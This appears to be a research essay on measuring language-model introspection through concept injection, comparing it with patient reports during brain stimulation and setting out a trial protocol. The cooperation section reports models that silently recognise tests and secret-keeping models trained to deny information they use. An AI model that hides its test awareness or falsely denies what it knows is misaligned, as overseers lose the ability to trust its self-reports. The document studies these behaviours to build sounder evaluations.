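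When a patient reports tingling in her left hand, a neurologist who knows where the electrode is could often have predicted at least which side she would feel it on. Her report is still accurate, and its agreement with the prediction is a reason to trust it. But the neurologist learns more from a report he could not have predicted, as when the man with electrodes on his temporal lobe began to remember high school. A report can therefore be accurate without privileged access, but it is most useful as a measurement when it adds to what the researcher already knows.

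For models, the outside predictor could be given the text, a record of past behaviour or the activations. A model's self-report might be more accurate than a predictor given only the text but less accurate than a decoder given the activations. The report would then show that the model has access to something beyond the text, although the decoder would be the better instrument.

### Injected states and ordinary ones

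Lindsey warns that concept injection is unlike anything a model encounters in training or use, so it is unclear how the results carry over to more natural conditions. This matters most if detection is content-agnostic. A mechanism that responds to anything unusual may trigger a report when "bread" is suddenly injected, but not when the model is processing a recipe for bread. A high detection rate for injections would then be no reason to trust the model's reports about its ordinary states.

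Some evidence from patients connects reports of stimulated states to reports of ordinary ones. Parvizi and colleagues note that when a seizure starts in a region, its aura closely resembles what patients report when doctors stimulate that region. Seizures are not ordinary states either, but no experimenter causes them. The nerve recordings that supported patients' reports of bodily sensations are closer to ordinary experience, because the signal reached the insula by its usual route.

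Lindsey asked Claude to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely its activations matched the vector for that word. The match was stronger when he told Claude to think about the word than when he told it not to, but it was above the baseline in both cases. The pattern appeared in every model he tested.

The state in this experiment came from an instruction, not an added vector. The experiment tested control rather than reporting, and Claude could have named the word by rereading the prompt. A test of self-report would need a state that arises during normal processing but doesn't appear in the text. The sport that Claude silently chose in Anthropic's experiment comes close.

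### Cooperation

A patient in awake surgery has a good reason to report accurately, because the surgeon will use her answers to decide what to remove. But a patient who is eager to help may report too much, or follow the surgeon's lead as Sjöberg describes, so sham trials and neutral questions are still necessary.

A model has no comparable stake in an accurate map, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. It may also recognise the test without saying so. According to a summary by the website Noqta, natural language autoencoders found signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6 on about 16% of one set of test prompts and 26% of another, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

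Test awareness does not invalidate an injection experiment. The prompt usually announces the experiment anyway, and this awareness does not reveal which trials are real and which are shams. However, the error rates may not apply to ordinary work, where a model might report injections more or less carefully than in an obvious experiment.

A model can also deny having information that it uses. Karvonen and colleagues tested secret-keeping models, some of which had learned to answer as if the user were of a particular gender but to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Torrielli and colleagues note that activation oracles almost always name the right gender from these models' activations, so the denial does not show that the information is absent.

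Those models gave false denials because researchers had trained them to, so they aren't evidence that ordinary models misreport injected concepts. But a model that answers "no" to every question about injections may still be able to detect them. Gemma, for example, reported far more injections without its learned refusal.

Having a model choose from a list of options can reveal some kinds of holding back. A model with no information, choosing among ten equally likely concepts, should be right about 10 times in 100 independent trials. Its chance of never being right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. A model that always avoids the right answer must therefore have some information about it. But a model that deliberately guessed at random would look the same as one with no information, so researchers would also need to examine the scores and activations.

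### A protocol for a report-based experiment

Suppose that researchers want to know whether a model can detect and name a concept that they inject while it reads a passage. They could proceed as follows:

1. **State the claim.** Write down whether the claim concerns detection, identification or both, and which prompts, concepts and injection strengths it covers. Asiaee recommends defining this population before estimating anything. Choose the layer and strength with 100 concepts, then test the model on 100 others.
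2. **Prepare four kinds of trial.** Use 400 trials with a concept vector, 400 with a random vector that disrupts the later layers about as much, 400 in which the passage mentions the concept but there is no vector, and 3,000 shams. Vary the passages and the wording. Tell the model that an injection is possible, but not how likely it is.
3. **Stop the injection before the question.** Inject only while the model reads the passage, so that the vector cannot directly produce the words of the answer.
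4. **Ask each question in a separate copy of the trial.** In one copy, ask whether the model noticed anything unusual. In the others, ask whether there was an injection, ask for the concept from a shuffled list of ten, and ask a similar question whose answer is always "no", such as whether the model can feel its hands.
5. **Record evidence besides the answer.** Save the scores for "yes" and "no" and the activations in later layers. Have a decoder score the same ten concepts, and measure how often it is wrong on the shams too. Whoever grades the written answers should not know which trials were real.
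6. **Compare the model with an outsider.** Give a second model the passage and the first model's answer to the open question, and ask it to guess whether there was an injection and which concept it was. If it does as well as the first model, the reports may show nothing that a reader could not infer.
7. **Include a state that nobody injected.** Ask the model to choose one of ten words silently and keep it in mind while it copies a sentence. Use the activations during copying to estimate which word it chose, then ask the model. Test the method of estimation beforehand on words that the researchers chose.
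8. **Change the setting.** Repeat some of the trials during an ordinary task that does not look like an experiment, and compare both error rates with those from the main test.
9. **Report every count.** Include garbled answers, refusals and vague replies, with exact intervals for the yes-or-no results. If the model detects 20% of 400 injections, the true rate is probably between 16% and 24%, provided that the trials are independent. Trials that share a concept or a passage are not fully independent, so the interval should allow for this.

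Ordinary confidence intervals will be too narrow if the researchers check the results as they go and stop when they like what they see. Asiaee gives a simple method that needs 738 trials, fixed in advance, to estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within 5 percentage points. A version that remains valid however often the researchers look would have a margin of error of about 11 points after as many trials. Asiaee's more efficient method needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in his experiments.

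The researchers should also decide beforehand what each result would mean. If the model reports concept vectors more often than shams, random vectors and mentions in the text, and does not agree with the false claims, they can call this detection. To claim identification, they also need the model to name the concept correctly after the injection has stopped. Neither result would justify trusting the model's reports about its ordinary states unless the model also passed the test with the silently chosen word.
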